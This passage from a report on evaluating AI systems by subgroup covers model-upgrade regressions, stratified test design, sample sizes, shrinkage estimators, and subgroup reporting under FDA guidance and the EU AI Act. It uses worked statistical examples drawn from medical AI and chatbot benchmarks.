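| | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Every upgrade, including the direct one from GPT-5.4 to Sol, improved performance on some questions and worsened it on others on every benchmark. A company that looked only at average scores would have seen GPT-5.5 improve on all three benchmarks and missed that the model had become less reliable on one in twelve IFBench questions.

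Some of the losses matter only to certain users. Sol's 3.9-point fall on IFBench almost disappears under a looser scoring rule that ignores small differences in format. A person reading the answer might not notice these differences, but software that expects an exact format could stop working.

Xu and Wu chose benchmarks on which the models had room to change, so the percentages would probably be lower on easier tests. The lost questions may also be scattered across many subjects, in which case no particular group of users would suffer. The results by subject are suggestive but uncertain. With GPT-5.5, accuracy on SuperGPQA's medical questions fell by 3.2 points while the benchmark's average rose, but there were only 57 such questions, and accuracy more than recovered with Sol.

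Testing each question only once would have misidentified many of these changes. When Xu and Wu drew one answer per question from each model, 175 questions across the nine comparisons appeared to go from right to wrong. Only 87 of those were reliable losses, and the single answers missed another 115 reliable losses. Smaller studies are therefore harder to interpret. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), for example, a new prompt for GPT-4o-mini changed the result on 54 MMLU questions, for a net gain of only eight, but some of those changes may be noise.

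Average scores can also rise from one model to the next while a single skill declines sharply. *AI is ready, but are the students* (2026) reports that average accuracy on a physics test about graphs rose from 43% with GPT-4 to 84% with GPT-5, while accuracy on one question fell from 81.6% to 40%. GPT-5 apparently misread the graphs in that question's answer choices.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) found that GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than its predecessor on showing restraint when giving advice, while its average over nine qualities fell by only 0.32. The loss in restraint could affect vulnerable users, though GPT-5.4 later recovered most of it.

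### Finding failing groups automatically

Once researchers know which cases a model gets wrong, they can use a program to look for groups among them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues used a simple program that grouped X-rays by how similar the model's internal activity was, then compared the groups' error rates. Among collapsed-lung cases, 17% of those in the high-error group had a chest drain, compared with 84% in the low-error group. A radiologist comparing the two groups might have quickly noticed that the model did worse on patients without drains.

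On X-rays of bones and joints, the same program failed to separate two groups on which the model performed very differently. The model was much better at recognising abnormal X-rays with metal implants than those with degenerative joint disease, yet implants appeared in 29% of the program's high-error group and 26% of its low-error group. An automatic search can therefore miss a group on which a model does poorly.

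*Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) suggests one reason why a search based on a model's internal activity may miss some failures. Training teaches the model to ignore differences that should not affect the diagnosis, such as how a machine produced the image, so the search may not detect one of these differences even when it causes errors. Sorting patients by age, sex or other recorded facts can also miss failures, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that failing groups do not always match the information that developers have.

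There is less evidence on whether people can use what these tools find. They have to work out what the cases in a group have in common, then recognise new cases of the same kind before the model gets them wrong. This is easy when the cases share a chest drain, which is visible on the X-ray, but it may be impossible for an OODSelect subset that nobody can describe. Bohacek and colleagues' method produces so many results that they sometimes used another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to filter and summarise them. Such a summary can leave out a rare but serious weakness.

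These researchers mainly tested whether their methods find weak areas, not whether people make better decisions with the results. An experiment could measure that directly. One group of doctors would see the patient groups that a tool had found, another would see a random sample of the model's errors, and both would predict which new patients the model would get wrong. If the first group did no better, the tool would have found a pattern in the data without helping anyone avoid the failures.

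## Stratified evaluation and its limits

Reanalysis can use only the cases a benchmark already has. In a stratified evaluation, the designer plans enough cases for each stratum in advance. If an overall figure is also needed, the designer averages the strata's scores, weighting each score by that stratum's share of real users.

### How many cases a group needs

If a group makes up 2% of a 1,000-item test, it has 20 items. A system that gets 16 of them right scores 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 92%, so the system may serve the group very well or fail two people in five.

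This interval comes from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples. A more familiar formula takes the score p on n items and gives

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

which here is 62% to 98%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against using it for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. On a 20-question test of how well models use software tools, it produced some intervals that ran past the ends of the scale and others with no width at all. A model that gets 20 out of 20 would seem certain never to fail, whereas Wilson's formula gives it 84% to 100%.

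The usual formula is still good enough for planning. To estimate a score p with a margin of m on either side, a designer needs about 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² cases, which comes to 246 for a score of 80% and a margin of five points. If a group makes up 2% of users, a test that samples users at random would need about 12,300 cases to include 246 from that group, while a stratified test can draw the 246 directly.

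Those 246 cases must be independent. If a designer writes 15 scenarios and makes 16 variants of each, the test has 240 cases, but a system that fails one variant of a scenario will often fail the others. When the correlation between variants of a scenario is 0.5, the 240 cases provide about as much information as 28 independent ones (240 / [1 + 15 × 0.5]).

### Dividing a fixed budget

Most designers can test only a limited number of cases. The table shows three ways to divide 1,000 cases between the users of an imaginary health service, with the margin of error for each score in brackets.

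| Conditions per user | Share of users | True score | Proportional | Neyman | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 80% | 90% | 800 (±2.1) | 746 (±2.2) | 333 (±3.2) |
| Two or three | 18% | 80% | 180 (±5.8) | 224 (±5.2) | 333 (±4.3) |
| Four or more | 2% | 60% | 20 (±21.5) | 30 (±17.5) | 334 (±5.3) |
| All users | 100% | 87.6% | 1,000 (±2.0) | 1,000 (±2.0) | 1,000 (±2.7) |

Equal allocation cuts the margin of error for the most complex users from 21.5 points to 5.3. The margin for the overall score grows by 0.7 points, which seems a reasonable trade-off.

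Neyman allocation gives each stratum cases in proportion to its size multiplied by how much results vary within it. As *TS-Neyman* (2026) explains, this minimises the error in the overall score for a given budget. It does not aim for precise scores for each group, and here it gives the most complex users just 30 cases. The designer must also guess the variation in advance. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) based that guess on automatic scores to choose which answers human graders should check. The method reduced the squared error of the overall score for 13 of 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but increased it for the other six, by up to 71.7%.

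Simpler stratified designs barely improve the estimate of the overall score, so the main reason to stratify is to see how the model performs on each group. In *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026), equal and proportional allocation both had about 91% of the squared error of plain random sampling on a revised version of MMLU.

After equal allocation, the designer has to weight each group's score by its share of the population to get the overall average. A simple average of the three scores in the table is 76.7%, far below the true 87.6%. As with CLIMB, the designer can also reweight the same results to get an average for a different mix of users, without another test.

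Within each stratum, the designer should draw cases at random. Reviewing the conversations that users complained about, as companies often do, is a poor substitute. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, simulated this practice by sampling rejected chatbot replies at about twice the rate of the others. Their estimates of user satisfaction were biased, and a larger sample narrowed the intervals without moving them closer to the truth.

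Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, ran a stratified evaluation of 28 models. They recruited 23,404 people in the US and UK through Prolific, the company they work for, and asked each person to chat with two anonymous models and pick the better one. Their 22 strata covered age, ethnicity and political affiliation in each country, and they weighted the overall results to match census data. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. One Mistral model came second among British users under 35 and tenth among those aged 55 or over.

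Even this study had little data for each pair of models. The 28 models form 378 pairs, so the smallest stratum, with 1,848 comparisons, had about five per pair. The study also measured which model people preferred, so it does not show whether older users received worse answers.

### Choosing the strata

Demographic traits are the easiest basis for strata, because many organisations record them and a census supplies the population shares. Stratifying by them can reveal failures on atypical users, but a person's age or ethnicity is a poor guide to whether their needs interact. Scoring one trait at a time can also hide a failure. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, asked people to complete τ-bench's retail tasks with a customer service agent based on GPT-4o. The American participants were White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African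 American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Age | Success, Standard American English | Success, AAVE | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 45% |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46% |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 43% |

The gap between the dialects grows from 8 points in the youngest group to 19 in the oldest. A designer who stratified by age alone would miss this and conclude that age hardly matters. The oldest AAVE group had only 22 people, so its score is imprecise, but the difference between dialects at that age was statistically clear.

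Grouping users by their number of medical conditions works better for complex users, because the groups have a natural order and medical records show how common each number is. But a count treats all pairs of conditions alike. Someone with high blood pressure and mild arthritis may need little more than the usual advice for each, while having both heart failure and kidney disease can rule out the usual drugs.

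An AI designer who groups users by predicted risk, as trial researchers do, has to choose which risk to predict. A patient's risk of hospital admission indicates how much harm a bad answer could do, but not how likely the system is to give one. Someone with a single severe disease may be at high risk of admission and still ask an easy question.

A designer could instead define strata by how the user's needs interact. One stratum might hold cases where the treatment for one condition worsens another, such as the woman asking about painkillers, and another might hold cases where two needs compete for the same money, such as a person who skips meals to repay a debt. A few such types can cover thousands of combinations, and they reflect what makes these questions hard more closely than other strata do. However, an expert has to classify every case, and no census records how many users have each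 type of problem, so a designer can report a score for each type but has no sound weights for combining them into an overall score.

### Too many combinations

The number of trait combinations grows too fast for each one to have its own stratum. Ten yes-or-no conditions make 45 pairs and 2¹⁰ = 1,024 complete profiles. At 246 cases per stratum, covering every profile would take about 252,000 cases. Covering every pair would take at most 11,070, and fewer in practice, because a patient with three conditions counts toward three pairs.

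Testing pairs of conditions is a reasonable compromise, but it can miss problems that arise only when several conditions occur together. Dumbreck and colleagues describe a man with diabetes and three other conditions. A system could handle each of his drug conflicts separately and still fail to give him good advice.

Splitting even a large dataset by two traits can leave very few people in some groups. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined a census dataset of 48,842 people that researchers often use to test for unfairness. Some groups defined by race and gender had fewer than 50 members, and many defined by race and ten-year age band had only one.

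Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how large a group must be for a test to detect unfair treatment. If a system refuses half of all applicants, it must refuse at least nine members of a group of ten before the difference is significant in their test. If it refuses 90% of all applicants, the group needs at least 35 members for a significant difference, even if the system refuses every one. A fair system with that refusal rate would refuse everyone in a group of 20 about 12% of the time.

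As in the asthma trials, "no significant difference" may only mean that there were too few people to detect one. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) planted a 15-point gap in simulated data and detected it in about 95% of runs when the group had 120 members, but in about 9% when it had five. The paper recommends calling such a group "unresolved" and publishing its size, its raw result and the smallest gap the test could have found. Positive results in tiny groups also need caution. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) found that standard significance tests are poorly calibrated at very small sizes.

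### Why the worst-group score looks too low

Even if a system is right 80% of the time for every group, some groups will score lower than others by chance in any test, and the worst-group score is the score of the unluckiest group. The table gives the lowest score a designer should expect from such a system.

| Number of groups | 20 cases per group | 246 cases per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 69% | 77% |
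| 50 | 58% | 74% |
| 200 | 53% | 73% |

With 50 groups of 20 cases, a system that performs equally well on every group still appears to fail one of them more than 40% of the time. A company that tests five groups will usually report a better worst-group score than an equally good rival that tests 200, so companies can improve their scores by testing fewer groups.

Small samples also make it hard to identify which group is failing. If one of the 50 groups has a true score of 60% and the others 80%, the failing group's measured score will be below every other group's only about 36% of the time. With 246 cases per group, it almost always will be.

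Lum and colleagues found the same upward bias in six common measures of how much a system's performance differs between groups, including the gap between the best and worst. They divided 5,000 simulated people into between 5 and 150 groups, and every measure exaggerated the true differences. To correct this, they calculate the variance between the groups' scores and subtract the variance expected from chance. For example, if 50 groups of 20 cases each all have a true score of 80%, chance alone gives their measured scores a standard deviation of about nine points, and the corrected variance is roughly zero.

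The correction can change a conclusion. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict which people in the census data had high incomes. The share of high earners the model found differed clearly between races and between age groups before the correction, but afterward the data were compatible with no difference.

Their method estimates how much scores vary across all the groups but does not identify the worst one. A designer can check the lowest-scoring group by testing it again on new cases. The second score is free of this bias because the designer did not use it to choose the group.

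### Borrowing strength from other groups

A designer who can't collect more cases can use other groups' results to improve the estimate for a small group. Using each group's own average gives estimates that are right in the long run but erratic in small samples. Using the overall average for every group gives steady estimates that are wrong wherever groups differ. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that finds a compromise between the two.

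SureMap treats the score of a group such as women over 64 as the sum of four parts: a level shared by everyone, an effect of being a woman, an effect of being over 64, and an effect specific to that combination. The estimate therefore draws on results for other women and for men over 64. SureMap uses a classical statistical formula to estimate from the data how large each kind of effect tends to be, without needing the true scores. It gives more weight to a group's own results when the group has more cases.

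Khodak and colleagues tested the method by taking small samples from large datasets and comparing its estimates with the results for the full data. On hospital records and on income predictions by a language model, it was more accurate than the alternatives, and it improved estimates most for small groups. On speech recognition it did about as well as an older method. Khodak and colleagues' method can also combine data from several organisations that use the same AI model. In a test with 50 US states and territories, this typically halved the error.

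The method assumes that a group's measured average follows a bell curve around the true value, which is doubtful for very small groups, and that individual results vary by the same amount in every group. More seriously, Khodak and colleagues warn that the method can make a system look fairer than it is, because it pulls each group's estimate towards the others and makes the groups look more alike than they are.

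A simpler formula from survey research, which Kawano and colleagues build on, shows how strong the pull can be:

estimate = γ × own score + (1 − γ) × expected score, where γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

The expected score is the score predicted from the other groups' results. The term σ² is the variance of the true differences between groups, and d is the variance that chance adds to the group's own score. Suppose most groups score about 85%, with a standard deviation of five points between them, but one group has both a measured and a true score of 50%.

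| Cases in the failing group | Weight on its own score | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 17% | 79% |
| 246 | 71% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 53% |

With 20 cases, the method makes a group that the system fails half the time look nearly normal. If the group's true score were 80% and its low result were bad luck, the same adjustment would correct the error. The method cannot distinguish the two cases, and it assumes the second because extreme groups are usually rare.

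This assumption is especially likely to fail for complex users. Suppose a system scores 90% for people with arthritis, 90% for people with kidney disease, and 40% for people with both. Neither condition alone predicts the failure, so if few people in the data have both, SureMap would pull its estimate for that group towards 90%. In Khodak and colleagues' tests, most of the gain in accuracy came from the shared level and the single traits, and adding effects for pairs of traits did not improve the estimates.

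Newer methods use more information. Kawano and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy on 34 types of task from about 27 questions each. Estimates based only on each type's own results were typically off by 8.2 percentage points. Pulling these estimates towards each other barely reduced the error, but adding data on how often earlier models had answered the same questions correctly, and on which benchmark each type belonged to, reduced it to 5.9 points. This information helps only if the new model fails on the same things as the old ones. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) instead uses the data to determine how much each group's estimate draws on the other groups. That should keep the other groups from distorting the estimate for a group that is plainly different, though a very small group may have too few cases to show that it differs.

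There is good evidence that borrowing improves estimates on average. *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026) cites identical late-stage drug trials in which borrowed estimates predicted subgroup results better than standard estimates did. But average accuracy across groups is itself an aggregate score, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cautions that a method can reduce total error and still give misleading intervals for any single group. A careful designer would publish each group's own score and interval beside the borrowed estimate, and collect more cases where the score and the estimate are far apart.

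### Expert answers for complex cases

Each added case needs a correct answer, and complex cases often need a specialist to supply it. Bowyer and colleagues cite a 510-contract legal benchmark that cost an estimated $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. At that price, 246 cases for one stratum would cost almost $1 million. AI graders are much cheaper. According to *LLM-based Relevance Assessment for Web-Scale Search Evaluation at Pinterest* (2025), Pinterest could not afford finely stratified tests of its search engine until it used a model for the labelling. But experts still have to check a sample of an AI grader's work in each stratum.

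Experts also disagree, as OpenAI's clinicians did about answers on mental health. *Performance Assessment Strategies for Language Model Applications in Healthcare* (Garcia, Sidulova and Badano, 2025) describes a study in which readers checked whether the facts supported each sentence of a hospital summary. The readers agreed 85% of the time on summaries written by an AI model and about 67% of the time on those written by people.

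Disagreement between experts lowers scores, probably most for complex users. Suppose one doctor writes the answers to a test, and an equally good doctor would agree with 90% of the answers to simple cases and 70% of those to complex ones. An AI system as good as the second doctor would score 90% and 70%. A reader would see a 20-point gap and blame the system, although it gave both groups equally good advice.

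To detect this, designers can have a second expert answer some cases in every stratum and report how often the two experts agree. They can also score answers on the points where experts agree. Two doctors may prefer different painkillers for the woman with kidney disease, but both would probably mark an answer wrong if it recommended ibuprofen without a warning.

### Synthetic cases

Designers can easily fill a rare stratum by inventing its members, as Kesmen and colleagues did for CLIMB. But invented people may be least realistic in the groups where they are most needed. Seshadri and colleagues compared an AI agent's success with real and simulated users on 18 tasks at six levels of difficulty. The simulation misestimated the agent's success rate by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

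Simulated users gave success rates that were sometimes too low and sometimes too high. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with 31% of the American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded with 60% of simulated users, it succeeded with 39% of real ones. The same agent's success on the full set of retail tasks also ranged from 67% to 76%, depending on which model played the customer.

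Random variation inflates average errors of this kind, as Lum and colleagues showed for similar measures. But it probably explains little of the difference between the two dialect groups, because they were similar in size. A designer who has to use synthetic cases could recruit a few dozen real people from each stratum and check whether the simulation predicts their results.

### Groups nobody thought of

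Stratifying cannot help a group the designer did not list. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, point out that a subgroup test can also miss a problem because it uses the wrong features, and its output is then the same as when no problem exists. On synthetic patient data, their tool for tracing the cause of a disparity was right in all 144 cases when they gave it suitable features. With the wrong features, it missed all 48 cases in which the model itself was responsible, and its output gave no sign of the mistake.

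Programs that search for unnamed groups can suggest new strata, but only from cases in the data. A designer can therefore set aside part of the budget to test a random sample of all users and have someone read the failures. This works poorly for very rare groups. A group that makes up one user in 1,000 has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 1,000 cases, and if present, it will probably account for only one or two.

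For groups too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends examining how the system reaches its decisions. If a chatbot is instructed to answer questions about painkillers without asking about other illnesses, a reviewer can see the risk to people with kidney disease without needing test cases that include them.

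## Subgroup reporting and its limits

A published breakdown puts each group's score beside the average. Readers also need to know who belongs to each group, how many cases it contains and how uncertain its score is. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* reports all of this for an AI system used as the second reader of breast X-rays. The study covered 45,602 women and compared this arrangement with human readers in groups defined by age, ethnicity, breast density, local deprivation, type of screening visit and make of X-ray machine.

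The researchers saw no notable differences across the groups. On Siemens machines, the AI arrangement found 5.7 percentage points fewer of the cancers, but that group had only 35 cases, and the interval ran from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. Without the case counts and intervals, readers might have mistaken the Siemens result for a proven failure. Of the 29 groups, 25 had fewer than 300 cancers. The system probably has no large weakness in the bigger groups, but these results don't show that it serves all 29 equally well.

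### Why the best possible model can score unevenly

Even with unlimited data, a gap in scores between groups does not prove that a model treats one of them badly. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can make the best possible prediction for every person and still score differently across groups, because some people's outcomes are harder to predict.

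Suppose a model uses one blood test to predict whether a patient has a disease. A given result means the same thing at any age, and the model can do no better than choose the more likely answer.

| Blood test | Patients who have the disease | Best answer | Correct | Share of younger patients | Share of older patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | No disease | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Borderline | 40% | No disease | 60% | 10% | 50% |
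| High | 95% | Disease | 95% | 10% | 20% |

The model is right for 91.5% of younger patients and 77.5% of older ones. Older patients have more borderline results, and no model could do better for them with this test alone. Knowing about the gap still helps a doctor, who might order a second test for older patients. Complex users may often be in the same position, because one illness can make the signs of another harder to recognize.

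A model with equal scores across subgroups can be worse than one with unequal scores. A second model that scored 77.5% for both age groups would misdiagnose 14 more of every 100 younger patients than the first model and would be no more accurate for older patients.

Subgroup scores can also be equal because the test measures the wrong thing. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used algorithm that treated healthcare spending as a sign of medical need, and so underestimated how ill Black patients were. A model like this could predict spending equally well for every group, so a breakdown of its accuracy by group would look fair. Pfohl and colleagues add that fairness depends on how people use a prediction, which accuracy scores can't measure.

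### When the data leave people out

Comparisons between groups are less trustworthy if a person's health affects whether they enter the dataset. In one simulation by Pfohl and colleagues, people without the outcome have an 80% chance of entering the dataset in both groups, but people with the outcome have a 50% chance in the first group and a 25% chance in the second. This could happen in practice if the second group had less access to the specialists who diagnose a disease.

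Apply those chances to 1,000 people from each group, all with a true risk of 40%.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, in the data | 200 | 100 |
| People without the disease | 600 | 600 |
| Of these, in the data | 480 | 480 |
| Apparent risk | 29% | 17% |

A model trained on these records would learn risks of 29% and 17%, and a test on more records from the same source would confirm both figures. The model would underestimate everyone's risk, especially the second group's, but breaking the results down by group would not reveal the error. To find it, somebody has to know how people came to be in the data.

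Other kinds of selection do less damage. If a dataset has few older people but includes them regardless of their health, the model's score for them is uncertain but not biased. If it leaves out older people with borderline blood tests, the model's predictions remain correct for each test result, but its score for older patients appears to be 95% instead of 77.5%. A benchmark that excludes complicated cases can overstate a system's performance in the same way.

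### Comparing like with like

Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state why they think the groups differ, and then check whether that reason accounts for the gap. The table gives four simple patterns for a model that is not given the patient's group.

| How the groups differ | Example | What can account for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of characteristics | Older people have more borderline results | The test results |
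| Meaning of characteristics | A borderline result signals more disease in older people | Neither test results nor disease alone |
| How common the disease is | The disease is commoner in older people but looks the same | Who has the disease |
| How the disease appears | The disease is equally common but causes different symptoms in older people | Neither symptoms nor disease alone |

To check for the first pattern, an evaluator reweights the whole test set to match the older group's mix of blood results. The evaluator weights each patient in proportion to the chance that someone with the same result is older. In the blood test example, the reweighted score for everyone is 77.5%, the same as the older group's score, so the mix of results accounts for the entire gap.

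A remaining difference suggests another cause. Suppose that 55% of older patients with borderline results have the disease. The model still answers "no disease", so it is right for only 45% of them, and its score for older patients falls to 70%. A model given the patient's age could do better by answering "disease" for these patients.

This comparison can understate the problem because the whole test includes the older patients. If they make up half of the test, the reweighted score for everyone is about 71%, only one point above their own score. Reweighting the younger patients alone gives 77.5%, so the full gap is 7.5 points. But Pfohl and colleagues warn that comparing groups directly like this can give unstable results when one group contains few people of a kind common in the other.

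The researchers also tried the method on California census data, grouping people by race and ethnicity. When the model predicted who had public health insurance, other recorded characteristics generally did not account for the gaps between groups, and adding race and ethnicity improved predictions for nearly every group. When it predicted who earned more than $50,000, the other characteristics accounted for more of the gaps, and adding race and ethnicity helped less.

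Adjustment can also hide a failure that a better model would avoid. Suppose a chatbot gives poor advice to anyone with four conditions, and older users are more likely to have four. Reweighting by number of conditions would remove the age gap, but older users would still get worse advice. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot always distinguish a poorly fitted model from an unavoidable difference. Evaluators should therefore publish both the original and adjusted gaps. Comparing the system with human experts within each group, as the breast screening study did, also helps show how much of a low score is avoidable.

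### Publishing the result for every question

A breakdown normally shows results only for the groups its publisher chose. In *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-level Benchmark Data*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue for publishing item-level results, which include each question, each model's answer and the score for that answer. Other researchers could then form their own groups. Jiang and colleagues have started a collection called OpenEval, with more than 8 million answers and scores for over 225,000 questions from 64 benchmarks.

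Outsiders can find groupings that no designer would have thought to report. In one test of simple deduction, models must work out, for example, what Emily fears if she is a wolf and wolves are afraid of mice. Jiang and colleagues grouped the test's 1,000 questions by the pattern of models' scores and got three clusters, which largely corresponded to the animal in the correct answer. Some models may have favoured particular animals instead of working out the answer.

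Item-level results can also expose bad questions. On a few MMLU questions, models that did well on the rest of the exam did worse than weaker models, which can be a sign of an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key. Such errors matter most in small groups, where two wrong answer keys among 20 cases could lower a good system's score by ten percentage points.

The main objection to publishing test questions is leakage. If developers train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, its score can rise without any benefit to users. Some researchers would therefore encrypt tests or restrict access to them. Jiang and colleagues reply that secrecy widens the gap between what test owners and outsiders know, and that openness lets more people detect leaks. This is only partly convincing, because detecting a leak does not repair the test, and complex cases with expert answers are expensive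 to replace.

A test's owner could compromise by publishing each question's score and labels without its text. Outsiders could then regroup the results only by the existing labels. The radiologist who discovered that a model was missing untreated collapsed lungs had to look at the X-rays to see which patients had drains. The owner could allow that kind of search by publishing everything after retiring the test, though the results would describe older models.

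Publishing item-level data also raises privacy concerns. The risk is small for exam questions and invented patients, but a record of a 91-year-old man with three named illnesses could identify him even without his name. Unusual combinations of traits make a person easier to recognise, so the risk is greatest for the atypical users whom item-level data could help most. Omitting very small groups from published results protects these people, but readers then cannot see how well the system works for them. A developer could instead let approved researchers submit their own groupings and receive only each group's scores.

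### How often medical AI devices report subgroup results

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the medical devices it clears. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) examined the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared up to July 2023. Only 60 (8.7%) reported performance separately for any subgroup. The share rose from 2.5% of devices cleared before 2021 to 19.3% of those cleared later.

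Of those 60 devices, 49 had results by sex, 37 by age and 17 by race or ethnicity. Diabetes was the only illness among the groupings Lin and colleagues list, and it appeared once. A doctor could therefore learn almost nothing from these summaries about how the devices perform for complex users.

Other counts are higher because they measure something else. Almarie and colleagues found that 45.8% of summaries for the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 gave the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients tested. This shows who took part but not how well the device worked for them. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) counted only devices with a reported clinical study. It found information on sex subgroups for 28.7% of them and on age subgroups for 23.2%, but this information was not necessarily a separate performance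 score.

Published studies of commercial radiology AI seldom report performance by demographic group. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 such studies. Of these, 392 reported the number of patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity, but only 77 (14% of the 545) also reported the product's performance for those groups. More recent studies were not clearly more likely to report performance by group.

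One chest X-ray product found an average of 84% of the cases it should have. Women made up an average of 47% of patients. If they also made up 47% of the patients with disease, the product's rate for women could be as low as 66%, by the calculation in the first section. A breakdown by sex would give the measured rate for women instead of a wide range of possible rates.

*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* found no approved product in Japan with published performance by age, sex or ethnicity. Three products, 15% of those reviewed, had results by make of scanner. One detected 65% of lung nodules on GE equipment and 69% on Canon equipment. These results help a hospital choose a scanner but do not show for which patients the software performs poorly.

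Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, caution that a missing breakdown does not mean the FDA ignored the issue, because companies submit more information than the public sees. The American figures may also be out of date. *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the FDA had authorised 1,430 AI devices by the end of 2025, about twice as many as Lin and colleagues examined.

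### Rules and voluntary reports

In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to explain in a device's labelling how the device performs across important subgroups. Its examples are sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and the equipment that collects the data. It also asks for a confidence interval with every performance estimate and a description of known limitations, such as training data that include few patients with a rare form of the disease. The subgroup examples do not include patients' other illnesses, though a manufacturer could add them.

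The draft is not binding. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* puts the final version on the B-list, below the agency's top priorities. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is also among the priorities for fiscal 2027. Rules for medical devices that use generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, are at an earlier stage. The FDA (2026) asked in an August discussion paper how it should evaluate and monitor these devices.

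The European Union's AI Act goes further for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include, "when appropriate", the system's performance for the specific people or groups it is meant to serve. Annex IV requires developers to record accuracy for such groups in their technical documentation. The Act does not list which groups to report, so developers have some freedom to choose.

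These duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws. The duties depend on a system's intended purpose, so they may not cover a general chatbot even if many people ask it about their health.

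Developers also publish some results voluntarily. A model card briefly describes a model's purpose, performance and weaknesses. The FDA's draft includes a template for model cards but does not require them. A system card is usually longer and covers safety tests of an AI product. OpenAI's report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, for example, breaks down some results by type of case. Readers would also need results by type of user to find out whether the models handle a crisis equally well for a teenager and a pensioner.

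### Choosing groups that look good

A developer can publish accurate figures and still hide a failure by choosing how to group users. Suppose a system gets these results on a test of 1,000 users.

| Age | Users | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–39 | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| 40–64 | 350 | 315 | 90% |
| 65–79 | 180 | 153 | 85% |
| 80 and over | 70 | 42 | 60% |

The worst-group score is 60% if the developer reports all four age groups, 78% if it divides users at age 65, and 85% if it divides them at 40. A buyer who saw only the last score would not suspect that the system fails two in five of its oldest users.

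Regulators could prevent this by fixing the groups in advance or requiring developers to publish every grouping they tested. Fixed groups make products easier to compare, but they also let developers know which results will count. A team with limited time has good reason to improve results for the reported groups first. Results for unreported groups could even get worse, since upgraded models often fail some questions they used to answer correctly while getting others right for the first time. This prediction is based on incentives, like the warning about paying doctors to follow guidelines. An evaluator could test it by keeping some groups secret and checking whether their results improve as fast as those of the published groups.

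Voluntary reporting also puts honest developers at a disadvantage. A company that publishes a score of 60% for users over 80 may lose customers to a rival that has the same weakness but doesn't publish a breakdown. Walston and colleagues found no sign that manufacturer-funded studies reported subgroup results less often than other studies. But their estimate was imprecise, since the odds of reporting could have been anywhere from half to nearly twice those of other studies, and they could not count studies that companies never published.

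Pressure to close a gap can also backfire. The developer in the blood test example cannot raise the score for older patients without better information about them, but could easily close the gap by lowering the score for younger ones. A regulator who asks for each group's score to improve, or at least not fall, gives better incentives than one who asks only for equal scores.

### What a breakdown can tell one person

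Publishing a low score for a group does not fix the failure, so somebody still has to retrain the system, change how people use it or withdraw it for that group. Lui and Wang therefore argue that public summaries should name who is responsible for acting on a problem and explain how patients can seek a remedy. They also propose stating plainly which groups a developer did not test.

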